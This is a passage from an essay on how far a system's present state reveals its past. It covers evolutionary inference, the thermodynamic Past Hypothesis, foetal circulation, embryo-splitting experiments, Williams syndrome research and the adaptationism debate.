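| It acts against A | About 32,000 |
| There is none (drift) | 19 |
| It favours A | 2.4 |
| It favours the rarer trait | Almost exactly 1 |

If selection favours A, the trait has about a 41 per cent chance of taking over even when it starts in 5 individuals, so its success provides little evidence that it was once common. If selection acts against A, that chance is only about 1 in 54,000, so its success is very strong evidence that it was once common. With much stronger selection, the top two rows could change places, and so could the bottom two, but drift would stay in the middle. Sober and Steel show that the order also holds over a long enough finite time if mutations are rare enough.

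They connect this result with Darwin's remark about working out which species are related. He wrote that useful features are "almost valueless" for this purpose, because unrelated animals can adapt to similar conditions in similar ways. Whales and fish both have fins, but anything that swims would benefit from them. Useless or harmful similarities are much better evidence of a common ancestor.

Sober and Steel give a simplified argument for Darwin's principle. Suppose a species has probability *p* of having a certain trait. Two species that separated very recently will both have it with probability of about *p*, because they have had little time to diverge. Two species with no common ancestor will both have it with probability *p* × *p*. The ratio in favour of common ancestry is therefore 1/*p*, which is only 2 if the trait has an even chance of evolving, but 1,000 if it has one chance in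 a thousand.

For the same reason, the dent in the heart's wall is better evidence of how the heart formed than the shape of its valves is.

Sober and Steel also found that selection doesn't always make the past harder to infer. If selection favours whichever trait is more common, a trait that starts out rare almost never takes over, so the present state is better evidence of the past than it would be under drift. So to judge what a trait can show about the past, we need to know what kind of selection spread it.

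### The half-melted ice cube

Someone who knows a system's mechanism perfectly can still draw a false conclusion about its past. David Albert's *Time and Chance* (2000), a book on the philosophy of physics, shows this with the example of ice melting in warm surroundings.

A physicist looks at a glass of warm water with a half-melted ice cube in it. She knows the laws of motion and what the glass looks like, but not the position and speed of every molecule. An enormous number of molecular arrangements would look exactly like this glass, and she gives them all equal weight. In nearly all of them, the ice will be more melted in five minutes, so her method makes the right prediction.

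She then uses the same method to work out what the glass was like five minutes ago. Newton's laws are *time-symmetric*, which means that if a film of moving molecules obeys them, so does the film played backwards. For every arrangement in the glass, there is another with the molecules in the same places but moving in the opposite directions, which looks the same and gets the same weight. So if nearly all the arrangements lead to more melted ice in five minutes, nearly all of them must also have come from more melted ice five minutes ago. She has to conclude that the ice cube grew by itself in warm water and is only now starting to melt.

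She has the laws right, but she was wrong to give all the present arrangements equal weight when inferring the past. Real half-melted cubes come from whole ones, so their molecules must be in one of the very rare arrangements that lead back to a whole cube. The ice will go on melting from these arrangements just as it would from the others, which is why the method works for predicting the future.

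Albert first tries assuming that the cube was whole five minutes ago and giving equal weight to every arrangement that would have looked that way. This gets the last five minutes right, but the original problem returns for any earlier time. The method now implies that the cube was half-melted ten minutes ago. Assuming instead that it was whole ten minutes ago would only move the error further back.

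Albert concludes that the assumption must be about the beginning of the universe. Here, *entropy* measures how many molecular arrangements fit what we can see of a system. An ice cube in warm water has lower entropy than the lukewarm water left after it melts. The *Past Hypothesis* is the assumption that the universe began in a particular state of very low entropy. Albert thinks that if we give equal weight to the arrangements that fit that beginning, ordinary histories in which ice melts and people grow older become overwhelmingly probable.

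A photograph of the glass from five minutes ago can't show on its own what the glass was like then, because the photograph is also a present arrangement of molecules. The physicist's method would make it more likely that the picture formed by chance than that someone took it. Anyone who trusts the photograph is already assuming something about the past, as geologists do when they reject Gosse's idea that God created the rocks with fossils in them.

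Winsberg (2004), in *Can Conditioning on the “Past Hypothesis” Militate Against the Reversibility Objections?*, argues that Albert's Past Hypothesis doesn't explain why thermodynamic processes run in one direction. One difficulty is that the hypothesis is about the whole universe, whereas we want to explain what happens in a glass. A freezer lowers the entropy of the water inside it while raising the total, so we can't infer from a rising total whether a particular ice cube is melting. Albert would reply that his hypothesis also assigns probabilities to what happens in each glass, and makes normal melting overwhelmingly likely. That is plausible, but nobody can calculate these probabilities in detail for a real universe.

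*Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?* mentions two further objections. Stephen Leeds doubts that the hypothesis makes our conclusions about the past reliable, and John Earman denies that the very early universe had a well-defined entropy. If Earman is right, the hypothesis may not have a clear meaning. These are serious problems for Albert's solution, but they don't justify the physicist's conclusion about the ice, because she still needs an assumption about the past that she can't get from the laws of motion and the present look of the glass.

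### Where the model comes from

A sceptic could accept all these calculations and still object that they assume what we want to find out, because calculating any of these ratios requires a model of how the system formed. With the snails, we assumed that the trait flips equally easily in both directions and that we knew how often it flips.

The objection is strong, because a different model can make the same evidence worthless. Suppose again that 57 of 100 independent lineages show state 1, but that flips from 0 to 1 are more frequent than flips from 1 to 0, in the proportion 57 to 43. After a long time, about 57 lineages will be in state 1 whatever state the ancestor was in, so the ratio is 1 instead of 45. We can't tell from the count which model is correct, because 57 is about the most likely result under both.

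However, we don't always need to know the exact model. In all five of Sober and Steel's evolutionary processes, a population in which everyone has A favours the hypothesis that A was common over the hypothesis that it was rare, though the strength of this evidence varies enormously between processes. A biologist who knew only that one of the five had occurred could still draw a weak conclusion.

A better model requires evidence from outside the finished system, such as other cases that people have seen from beginning to end. The walker could visit the farm every evening and morning for a few months and count how often an open gate stayed open. But the observed cases have to be similar in relevant ways to the one in question; the Sun's planets, for example, were a poor guide to hot Jupiters.

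An experiment can create cases with a known history. In 1992, the biologist David Hillis and his colleagues grew a virus that infects bacteria and split it into separate lineages at times they chose, using a chemical to speed up mutation. They tried to reconstruct the family tree from the final viruses alone. All five methods they tested found the correct order of branching but gave different estimates of how much change had happened along each branch. One method also inferred features of the ancestors with more than 98 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that the methods can work, though the viruses had changed for far less time than most species and under much simpler conditions.

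When nobody can watch or repeat the process, a researcher can simulate it on a computer from many possible pasts and compare the results with the present. The researcher still needs some idea of which pasts to try. The physicists in the University of Notre Dame article assume they know something about how a system may have started before they work backwards from its present state.

Simulations are especially useful for finding out that the available evidence can't answer a question. If a thousand simulated marbles start all round the rim of a bowl and come to rest at the same point, measuring that point more precisely won't show where any one of them started. But a simulation can only show what follows from the rules its programmer chose. If Neptune moves outwards in a simulation and leaves Pluto in an orbit like its present one, astronomers still need evidence that the real Neptune moved.

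## Do earlier stages resemble the finished state? Evidence from embryos and infants

People can examine embryos and infants directly, so they can check guesses based on the adult. Biologists argued for centuries about one such guess, *preformation*, the idea that the germ of an animal is a miniature adult that only has to grow. Supporters of *epigenesis* thought instead that the parts arose one after another. *Reflections on the past, present and future of developmental biology* traces the question back to the ancient world and places the height of the dispute between the seventeenth and early nineteenth centuries.

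Embryologists no longer look for a miniature adult, but it is still tempting to think that an embryo or infant may already work like an adult, even if it looks different.

### How a foetus lives without breathing

Maimonides' orphan thought that nobody could live for months without breathing, eating or excreting. A foetus can because the placenta performs most of the functions of the lungs, gut and kidneys. The foetus's blood flows very close to the mother's there, taking up oxygen and nutrients and giving up carbon dioxide and other waste.

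*A review study of fetal circulatory models to develop a digital twin* describes the route blood takes through the fetus. Blood leaves the placenta through the umbilical vein. Some of it passes through the liver, and the rest bypasses the liver through the *ductus venosus* to reach the large vein that enters the right atrium. Most of this oxygen-rich blood then crosses into the left atrium through the *foramen ovale*, an opening in the wall between the upper chambers, and the left ventricle pumps much of it to the brain and the heart's own muscle.

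The right ventricle receives mainly blood that has given up much of its oxygen. It pumps this blood towards the lungs, but they are full of fluid and resist the flow. According to *Pathophysiology of Perinatal Asphyxia in Humans and Animal Models*, about 90 per cent of the blood bypasses the lungs through another short cut, the *ductus arteriosus*, which leads into the aorta. Some of the diverted blood supplies the lower body, and some returns to the placenta.

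An adult's blood passes through the right side of the heart, the lungs and the left side in turn. In a foetus, both sides pump blood to the body at once, an arrangement that *Utility of Fetal Echocardiography with Acute Maternal Hyperoxygenation Testing* calls parallel circulation. A physiologist who knew only adults would recognise the four chambers and the valves of a heart shortly before birth, but she would wrongly expect blood to pass through the two sides in turn.

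Blood arriving from the placenta has an oxygen pressure of only 32 to 35 millimetres of mercury, about a third of the usual level in an adult's arteries. The foetus still gets enough oxygen partly because its haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, binds oxygen more tightly than an adult's does.

This arrangement begins to change with the first breaths. Air fills the lungs and lowers their resistance to blood flow, which greatly increases the amount of blood passing through them to the left atrium. Clamping the umbilical cord cuts off the placenta, a low-resistance path for blood, and so raises resistance in the rest of the body. Pressure in the left atrium rises above pressure in the right and pushes a flap of tissue across the foramen ovale. The ductus arteriosus usually closes within 12 to 72 hours, according to *Prenatal Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, and *Transitional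 circulation and hemodynamic monitoring in newborn infants* says that the ductus venosus closes permanently within two weeks.

The orphan was right, though, to expect a foetus with complete limbs to stretch them and open its eyes. Foetuses do both in the later months of pregnancy.

### What an anatomist could infer from adults

Adults keep several remains of this earlier circulation. Most are cords of tough tissue that carry no blood.

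| In the adult | Before birth |
|---|---|
| The navel | The place where the umbilical cord joined the body |
| A cord from the navel to the liver | The umbilical vein |
| Two cords from the navel to the arteries of the pelvis | The umbilical arteries |
| The ligamentum venosum, a cord beneath the liver | The ductus venosus |
| The ligamentum arteriosum, a cord between the pulmonary artery and the aorta | The ductus arteriosus |
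| The fossa ovalis, a dent in the wall between the atria | The foramen ovale |

In about one in four adults, the flap over the foramen ovale never seals completely. Most of these people don't know it, because the higher pressure on the left side of the heart usually keeps the flap shut.

Suppose an anatomist has dissected thousands of adults but has never seen a pregnancy, an embryo or a newborn. If she knows that a blocked blood vessel can shrivel into a cord, she could reasonably guess that the cord between the pulmonary artery and the aorta was once a vessel. She could learn more from the quarter of the hearts she has dissected that have an unsealed flap. The flap lies on the left side of the wall and opens only to the left, so it would let blood through only if the pressure were higher on the right. The other three-quarters of the hearts have a dent in the same place, which suggests that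 they once had the opening too and gives her a reason to doubt that it is a disease.

Both passages lead around the lungs, so she could infer that blood once bypassed them. She could also infer from the cords at the navel that vessels once left the body there.

An anatomist who had studied only adults couldn't work out what the umbilical vessels once led to, because the placenta leaves the body at birth. She also couldn't tell from the fibrous cords those and other fetal vessels leave behind that 90 per cent of the blood from the right ventricle had bypassed the lungs, or that the flow through the bypass had reversed within minutes of the first breath. The cords are good evidence of how the fetal vessels were connected, but much weaker evidence of how the circulation worked.

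### Half an embryo or two whole ones

In 1888, the German zoologist Wilhelm Roux reported an experiment on two-cell frog embryos. He killed one cell of each embryo with a hot needle, and in many cases the other cell developed into half an embryo. *Understanding regeneration at different scales* explains that Roux thought the properties of each cell determined its fate after a few rounds of division. On this view, the two cells were already like the left and right halves of the finished animal.

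Three years later, Hans Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins, shaking embryos until their cells separated. Single cells from two-celled and even four-celled embryos could each grow into a complete, though small, larva. If Roux had been right, each cell from a two-celled embryo should have formed half a larva.

The results differed mainly because Roux had left the dead cell in place, and the living cell developed as if it still had a neighbour. When J. F. McClendon removed one of a frog embryo's two cells entirely in 1910, the other could form a whole embryo. Hans Spemann got whole animals from separated newt cells, as *Pluripotency and its layers of complexity* describes. He also found that a piece of the embryo formed a normal body only if it contained some of the material from the future back of the animal.

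Species also differ in this ability. *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* lists comb jellies and tusk shells among the animals whose early cells can't make up for missing ones, because material from the mother has already fixed what the cells will become.

Nobody could have predicted either result from the anatomy of an adult frog or sea urchin. An undisturbed embryo grows into one whole animal whether or not its early cells could have formed whole animals on their own, so the adult's anatomy has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between these two possibilities. Even watching every stage of normal development wouldn't have been enough, because finding out what a cell would do without its neighbour required taking the neighbour away.

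Identical twins are an exception, since they show that an early human embryo can split and form two people. But this evidence comes from an accident during development, and the resemblance between two adults would not reveal the split to anyone who didn't know that twins can come from one egg.

Driesch also drew the wrong conclusion from his result. He reasoned that no machine could be cut in two and leave two complete machines, so something other than physics and chemistry must guide an embryo. This was true of the machines he knew, but those were finished machines assembled from parts. Biologists have since found that cells can signal to each other and change what they become, although *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* says that the molecular details in separated embryos are still poorly understood.

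### From an adult's grammar to a newborn's mind

Psychologists face the same question about minds. Adults use detailed knowledge of their language that they usually can't explain. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with part of this knowledge, because what they hear is not enough to teach it. Philosophers and linguists call this the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*.

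The standard example is about questions. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" A child who heard only pairs like this might conclude that you make a question by moving the first "is" to the front. But that rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Adults instead move the "is" of the main clause and ask, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" The argument then runs:

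1. Adults follow the main-clause rule.
2. Nearly all the questions that children hear fit both rules.
3. Children do not go through a stage of following the first-"is" rule.
4. Therefore children have something, before they hear these questions, that favours the main-clause rule.

There is good evidence for the third step. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got thirty children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, but never the one that the first-"is" rule would produce. The second step is less secure. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that linguists had claimed the decisive sentences were very rare without counting them. They found examples in ordinary texts.

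Chomsky infers what children know about language at the start by subtracting what they could have learned from what they eventually know. He doesn't assume that the beginning resembled the end. The method is sound, but it requires knowing how much a child can learn from each sentence. If children can learn a great deal from indirect evidence, such as how words group together in other sentences, they need less innate knowledge.

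The conclusion is also only that the child has something that favours one rule. This could be knowledge of grammar or a general tendency to group things into units within larger units. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1998), in *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders*, describes a much stronger view, in which a child is born expecting nouns, verbs and rules of agreement, and only has to learn what form they take in the local language. She points out that everyone accepts some inborn contribution. People disagree about how detailed it is and whether it serves only language.

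### From selective damage to inborn modules

Another argument for inborn structure comes from people who lack a particular ability. Some patients with brain damage can tell where an object is but not what it is, while others can identify objects but not locate them. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, and many take it as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind, which they often call *modules*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave nine criteria for a module. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* explains that these include handling one kind of information and breaking down in a characteristic way.

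Several psychologists applied the same reasoning to genetic disorders. People with Williams syndrome are missing a small piece of chromosome 7. Their IQs are generally in the 50s and 60s, and they find spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks extremely hard, but many talk fluently. Ursula Bellugi and colleagues, in *Linking Cognitive Neuroscience and Molecular Genetics*, quote a 14-year-old called Crystal who described herself as "a professional book writer". Children with *specific language impairment* show nearly the opposite pattern, with poor grammar but otherwise ordinary intelligence.

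Steven Pinker thought that children with specific language impairment had trouble with the English past tense rule "add *-ed*", while children with Williams syndrome had the rule but struggled to remember exceptions such as "went". He called this contrast a "genetic double dissociation", in a passage quoted in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, 2002). If genes could damage one ability and spare the other, each ability might have its own inborn module.

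Karmiloff-Smith objected that this reasoning treats a child with a genetic disorder like an adult who has had a stroke. The adult's brain developed normally before the stroke, whereas a child with Williams syndrome has had a different brain from the start, and every later stage has built on that difference. Even if an adult's mind has modules, development may have produced them.

She used a simulated neural network to show how this could happen. It had two channels that received the same input, but activity changed quickly in one and slowly in the other. As the network learned, the fast channel came to represent where objects were, and the slow one what they were. Nobody had built in separate "where" and "what" modules, though someone who saw only the trained network might well have thought that its designer had.

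Her other example was a report of a "gene for hearing". In a large Costa Rican family, half the members began to go deaf at around age ten, and geneticists traced this to a single mutation. But the gene helps control the fibres that keep cells stiff in most of the body. The faulty version works well enough almost everywhere except in the sensitive hair cells of the ear. A very specific loss in an adult can therefore come from a fault in a gene that acts in most of the body.

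A cause can also disappear before anyone looks for it. Karmiloff-Smith suggests that some children with specific language impairment may once have been slow to process rapid changes in sound. This slowness could have disrupted their grammar at an important age and then become undetectable, much as some structures in a neural network matter only early in its training. She admits this explanation may be wrong, but if it is right, tests on adults would detect the impaired grammar but not its cause.

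### Testing infants against adults

Paterson and colleagues (1999) tested this objection in *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders*. Adults with Williams syndrome usually have larger vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome, but do worse on some number tasks. If the adult pattern were there from the beginning, infants with the two syndromes should differ in the same ways.

Paterson (2001), in *Language and number in Down syndrome*, describes the experiments in detail. For the vocabulary test, she and her colleagues recruited 15 infants with Williams syndrome and 22 with Down syndrome. These infants were about two and a half years old on average, but their mental age was about 16 months. There were also two comparison groups of 17 typically developing children, one with the same mental age and one with the same actual age.

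Each infant saw two pictures at a time, such as a cup and a clock, while the experimenter named one of them. An observer who couldn't see the pictures timed how long the infant looked at each. All four groups (infants with Williams syndrome, infants with Down syndrome, and typical children of the same mental age or the same actual age) looked longer at the named picture. The infants with Williams syndrome did not do clearly better than those with Down syndrome, and both groups performed more like the typical children of the same mental age than those of the same actual age.

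The number test included 13 infants with Williams syndrome, 22 with Down syndrome, and two groups of typically developing children, one of 16 and one of 14. The infants first saw a series of cards, each with two objects. They then saw two new cards side by side, one with two objects and the other with three. An infant who had noticed that the earlier cards always showed two objects should look longer at the card with three. The Williams group and both typical groups looked longer at that card, but the Down group didn't.

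Paterson compared these results with those of older children and adults, aged about 10 to 35. In the number task, nine people with Down syndrome and eight with Williams syndrome had to say which of two displays had more dots. People normally take longer to choose between close numbers, such as 7 and 8, than between distant ones, such as 2 and 7. The Down group clearly showed this effect, but the Williams group didn't show it reliably.

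| | Infants | Older children and adults |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Both groups delayed, with no clear difference between them | Williams group better than Down group |
| Number | Williams group told 2 from 3; Down group did not | Down group better than Williams group |

The number result is the more striking of the two because the order of the groups reversed between infancy and adulthood, so inferring the infants' abilities from the adults' would have given the wrong answer.

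The vocabulary result is weaker, because failing to find a difference between two small groups doesn't show they are the same. The researchers also left out any pair of pictures if the parents said the child didn't know both objects. This was a sensible way to avoid lucky guesses, but it meant the test measured whether infants recognised familiar words, whereas the adult test measured how many words people knew. A separate questionnaire for parents did show that both groups of infants knew fewer words than the typical children.

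Calling these children's abilities a starting state is also a problem, because the children had already been learning for more than two years. By Karmiloff-Smith's own reasoning, nobody should infer a newborn's abilities from a two-year-old's.

### What later studies found

Later work makes the number result harder to interpret. Paterson, Girelli and colleagues (2006), in *Are numerical impairments syndrome specific?*, reported it again with slightly fewer infants, and suggested that those with Williams syndrome might have looked at the new card because they found it hard to look away. Some of the same researchers had already found this "sticky fixation" when they studied the eye movements of infants with the syndrome. If sticky fixation explains the infants' long looks, those looks are weaker evidence about their understanding of number.

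Paterson's choice of two and three objects may also have mattered. Many psychologists think that infants keep track of two or three things individually but judge larger numbers approximately. *Small and Large Number Processing in Infants and Toddlers with Williams Syndrome* (2010) reports that infants with the syndrome could tell 2 from 3 but not 8 from 16. Adults with Williams syndrome may therefore have a problem with larger quantities that was already present in infancy but that Paterson's test was not designed to find.

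The difference between the adult groups also depends on the task. In *Understanding Number Line Estimation in Williams Syndrome and Down Syndrome*, Simms, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues (2019) asked 28 people with Williams syndrome and 25 with Down syndrome to place numbers along a line, and found no difference in how well the two groups did. But good performance went with different skills in each group, so people may have reached similar scores in different ways.

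Studies of early vocabulary disagree too. *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, a review of research based on parent questionnaires, describes one study in which two-year-olds with Down syndrome could say more words than those with Williams syndrome, and another that found the opposite. The second study's researchers attributed the disagreement partly to a mismatch in the children's ages in the first.

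The evidence is clearer that language in Williams syndrome isn't simply intact. *Pitch Processing in Children with Williams Syndrome* reports that a large body of research has found both strengths and weaknesses. Even Pinker's example of the past tense has not held up well. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe a larger study in which the special difficulty with exceptions disappeared once the researchers accounted for the children's general language delay. Typically developing children also master exceptions later than the rule.

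In research on faces, evidence from adults has been a better guide to infancy. Adults with Williams syndrome can score in the normal range on face recognition tests, which led some psychologists to infer an intact inborn module. But Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues found that these adults relied mainly on separate features, while other people relied more on how the features fit together. *Face processing in Williams syndrome is already atypical in infancy* later reported on infants who were shown a simple drawing of a face. Infants with Williams syndrome noticed when the eyes changed shape but, unlike typical infants, did not notice when the same features moved to new positions.

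In this case, the adults' scores were misleading, but the method they used to achieve them was a good guide to infancy. Someone who had studied that method closely could have guessed correctly, but could not have been certain, because an adult could also have started with the usual method and changed later.

### The same damage before and after learning

Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith used a simulation to test how much the timing of damage matters. They trained a small neural network to form the past tenses of 500 invented verbs, most of them regular. Without damage, the network learned every verb and applied the regular rule correctly to 77 per cent of new ones. They damaged the network in three different ways, either before or after training.

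| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Removing 80 per cent cut the score on regular verbs to about 90 per cent | Removing only 2.5 per cent had the same effect |
| Adding random noise to the network's activity | A noise level of 0.2 prevented all learning | The network still got some verbs right at a level of 0.7 |
| Making units respond more sharply to small changes in input | Little effect | The score on exceptions fell from 100 to 30 per cent |

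Losing even a few connections harms a trained network because the connections hold what it has learned. Before training they hold nothing, and the network can learn with those that remain. Noise does more harm when it is present from the start, because a trained network can tolerate some disturbance but an untrained one never gets a clear example to learn from. If the units respond too sharply from the beginning, training adjusts the connections to suit them.

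In another simulation, the network had two routes from input to output, one better suited to regular verbs and the other to exceptions. With normal training, each route partly specialised. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over some of its work, and the network as a whole performed worse. It would have been wrong to assume that the undamaged route had developed normally. They call this assumption *Residual Normality* and argue that psychologists need it whenever they explain a developmental disorder as a normal mind with one part missing.

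They don't claim it is always false. If one route could process only an object's position and the other only its shape and colour, neither could take over the other's function, and early damage to one might leave the other unchanged. The simulation can't show whether real minds are like this, which is an empirical question.

The simulation also gives some support for inferring how a system was formed from its finished state. Early and late damage could both make exceptions harder than regular verbs, but the patterns of scores differed. With noise, for example, a network damaged early scored 90 per cent on regular verbs and 69 per cent on exceptions, while one damaged late scored 87 and 79 per cent. Someone who knew both patterns could use the scores as evidence of when the damage had happened. But they would have to know that the damage was noise, and they could learn the patterns only by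 damaging networks at both times.

### The nativist replies

Nativists, who think the mind has a rich inborn structure, have not accepted these arguments. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2002) replies that no developmental disorder is evidence of a fundamentally abnormal mental organisation, and that the available evidence supports Residual Normality. It adds that a theory of modules can allow for change during childhood. This is right, since a module could be inborn and still take years to mature. An infant who lacks an adult's ability may therefore have an immature module rather than no module.

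Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith discuss a different reply by Max Coltheart and Jackson, who separate what is wrong with a person's mind now from what originally caused it. A child and a stroke patient who can't read invented words may have the same fault now, even if the child was born with it and the patient acquired it. A psychologist could find the fault without knowing its history. This is a fair defence of using disorders to study how the mind works, but it means giving up the claim that the present fault shows how the mind began.

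The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Developmental Disorders and Cognitive Architecture*, also argues, against Karmiloff-Smith, that developmental disorders provide evidence about the parts of the typical mind. *Commentary on Thomas* objects that a single network can produce opposite deficits. The network has more trouble with exceptions if it loses connections, and more trouble with regular verbs if their endings are unclear in its input. Even if Machery is right, we would still need to ask whether the parts were there at birth or formed later.

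### Following the same children

Most of the evidence about Williams syndrome comes from comparing separate groups of infants and adults. Paterson, Girelli and colleagues describe one exception, a study that followed the same people from an average age of 12 to 21. Their arithmetic stayed at about the level of a typical eight-year-old. But most of the development in dispute had already happened by the age of 12.

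A better study would test the same children repeatedly from the first months of life to adulthood. It would have to measure how they handle small and large numbers separately, along with their vocabulary, attention and hearing. If number skills depend on an inborn module that is faulty in Williams syndrome, number tests in infancy should predict an individual's later arithmetic even after the researchers allow for attention and general ability. If Karmiloff-Smith is right, early differences in less specific traits, such as how easily an infant looks away, should predict a wide range of later problems, and the number problem should become more distinct as the child grows.

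Finding enough children would be difficult. Estimates of how common Williams syndrome is range from one birth in 20,000 to one in 7,500, so a country with 600,000 births a year would have only about 30 to 80 new cases annually, and doctors would have to diagnose them very early.

Even a complete record from birth would show only which early differences tend to come before which later ones. To find causes, psychologists would have to intervene, as Driesch did when he separated a sea urchin embryo's cells to learn what they could do. They could train some infants, chosen at random, to shift their attention more easily. If those children were better with numbers years later than untrained children, that would be strong evidence that poor control of attention is part of the cause of difficulty with numbers.

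## Does what a part does now show why it arose?

Embryologists can separate the cells of a sea urchin embryo and see what each becomes, but nobody can watch the first eyes or feathers evolve. To explain why a part arose, biologists therefore often start from what it does now. Eyes let animals see, so they infer that eyes evolved because seeing helped animals survive and reproduce. People who rely heavily on this inference are called *adaptationists*.

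### The case for working backwards from use

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares inferring why a part arose from what it does now to reverse engineering. A company that wants to understand a rival's device buys one, takes it apart and asks what each component is for. Its engineers assume that the designers had a reason for nearly everything. Dennett thinks biologists can assume much the same about organisms, because natural selection tends to keep changes that help and remove those that do more harm than good.

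Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom made a similar case in *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990). An eye has a transparent front, a lens that focuses light, an iris that adjusts to brightness, and a layer of light-sensitive cells where the image falls. Most other arrangements of the same tissues would form no image. A process unrelated to seeing would almost never produce an arrangement that worked, but selection for seeing could reach one through small improvements. Pinker and Bloom concluded that natural selection is the only scientific explanation we have for such complex design. They thought grammar was complex in the same way and had evolved for communication.

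This argument depends heavily on how complex the part is. Suppose a part needs ten separate features to do its job, and an unrelated process would get each of them right one time in ten. That process would get all ten right once in ten billion attempts. Even if selection for the job succeeded just one time in a hundred, the likelihood ratio in its favour would be 100 million. If the part needed only one feature, the ratio could be at most 10.

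These ratios compare selection for the present job with a process unrelated to that job. They don't rule out selection for a different job followed by a change of use.

### Parts that changed their use

Friedrich Nietzsche argued in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887, second essay, section 12) that the origin of a thing and its eventual usefulness are entirely separate, because whoever gains power over an existing custom gives it a new purpose. He complained that historians of morals find a purpose in punishment, such as revenge or deterrence, and then assume that people invented punishment for that purpose. He applied the same argument to bodies, mocking the belief that the eye was made for seeing and the hand for grasping.

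In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word *exaptation* for a useful feature that selection did not build for its present role. One of their examples was the black heron, an African bird that spreads its wings over shallow water and looks for fish in the shade. This use does not show that wings evolved to cast shade. Another example was feathers, which they thought had first kept animals warm. Palaeontologists have since found feathers on many dinosaurs that could not fly.

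Adaptationists accept that parts change their use, but they reply that a part with a new use has usually either been reshaped for it or is doing something undemanding. Any opaque flap would shade the water, so the heron's use of its wings for shade gives us little reason to think that wings evolved for that purpose. Feathers may have begun as insulation, but a flying bird's main wing feathers are narrower on one side of the shaft than on the other, which helps in flight and would do nothing for warmth.

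This is a good reply to Nietzsche's claim that origin and use are entirely separate. If a part closely fits a demanding task, selection for that task probably shaped it at some stage, though not necessarily the first. The answer can also differ between an organ and its components. For example, the lens of a duck's eye evolved for seeing, but one of its proteins did not. That protein is also an enzyme that helps cells get energy from sugar.

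### By-products

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, drew attention to features that arise without being selected for any function. Their main example is the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left where the rounded arches supporting the dome meet at right angles. Each spandrel contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water into the narrowing corner. Gould and Lewontin say that the spandrels were an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches and that the artists then made use of them, though the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

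Dennett replied that the triangles could have been avoided. Builders knew other ways of supporting a dome over a square space, and he thought they had chosen this one partly because it provided good surfaces for mosaics. Even if he is wrong about that, the geometry explains only why there was a triangle to fill. The figures fit it so neatly because the artists made them fit.

Gould and Lewontin's biological examples are harder to dismiss. One comes from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher, who found the same V-shaped pattern in many kinds of mollusc, as ridges, grooves or colours. Many of these animals live buried in sediment, where nothing can see their colours. But in one flattened clam, the pattern forms translucent windows in the shell that let light through to algae living inside. Someone who studied only this clam would probably conclude that the pattern evolved to let in light. The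 other molluscs suggest that the pattern comes from the way shells grow, and that the clam's ancestors put it to use.

These shells also show a sign of selection. The pattern usually varies widely between individuals, but much less in species where it seems to have a function. Growth could therefore explain where the pattern came from, and selection could explain why it is more regular in some species.

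Gould and Lewontin's other complaint was that adaptationists accept plausible stories without testing them. They criticized a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked it less each time, and were also less aggressive towards their mates. Barash reasoned that a rival was a greater threat before the eggs were laid, when he could still father them. But the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that Barash could have checked this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study with a related species, the males never attacked their mates after seeing the dummy, and the researchers then suggested an adaptive reason for the difference between the species.

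An adaptationist can fairly answer that Barash's explanation was testable and that one careless inference doesn't discredit the method. But a decline in aggression is a single, simple feature that many processes could produce, so his explanation never had the kind of support that the adaptive explanation of the eye has. Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper attacked only the idea that natural selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

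### Skull sutures and live birth

Charles Darwin had already tested one of these stories by comparing mammals with birds and reptiles. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, and the joints between them, called sutures, let the bones shift as the head passes through the birth canal. In an undated note, *The open suture in the skull of human infants*, Darwin observed that naturalists often cited this as an adaptation. But young birds and reptiles have open sutures too, and they only have to get out of an egg. He concluded that the sutures must have some independent cause, and he used the example again in *On the Origin of Species*.

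Birds and reptiles have skull sutures even though they hatch from eggs. That alone doesn't show that sutures arose for something other than easing live birth, just as flightless penguins don't show that wings evolved for something other than flight. Sober (2010), in *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin*, explains that birds and reptiles matter because they share ancestors with mammals. If those ancestors laid eggs and already had sutures, the animals alive today can be explained by one change, the appearance of live birth in mammals. If the earliest shared ancestor had no sutures, they must have evolved at least twice. Sober calls the preference for the history with the fewest changes the principle of *parsimony*. In that history, sutures are older than live birth, so they cannot have arisen to make it easier.

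Sober uses the family tree that Darwin probably had in mind, in which birds are closer to mammals than to reptiles. Biologists now place birds among the reptiles, which weakens the argument if we consider only these three groups. Live birth could have appeared once in mammals, or an ancestor of birds and reptiles could have lost it once, and these explanations are equally simple. The platypus and the echidnas favor the first explanation, because they are mammals that lay eggs and their line separated very early from that of all other living mammals. If the shared ancestor of mammals, birds and reptiles had given birth to live young, egg-laying would have had to evolve twice, so that ancestor more probably laid eggs.

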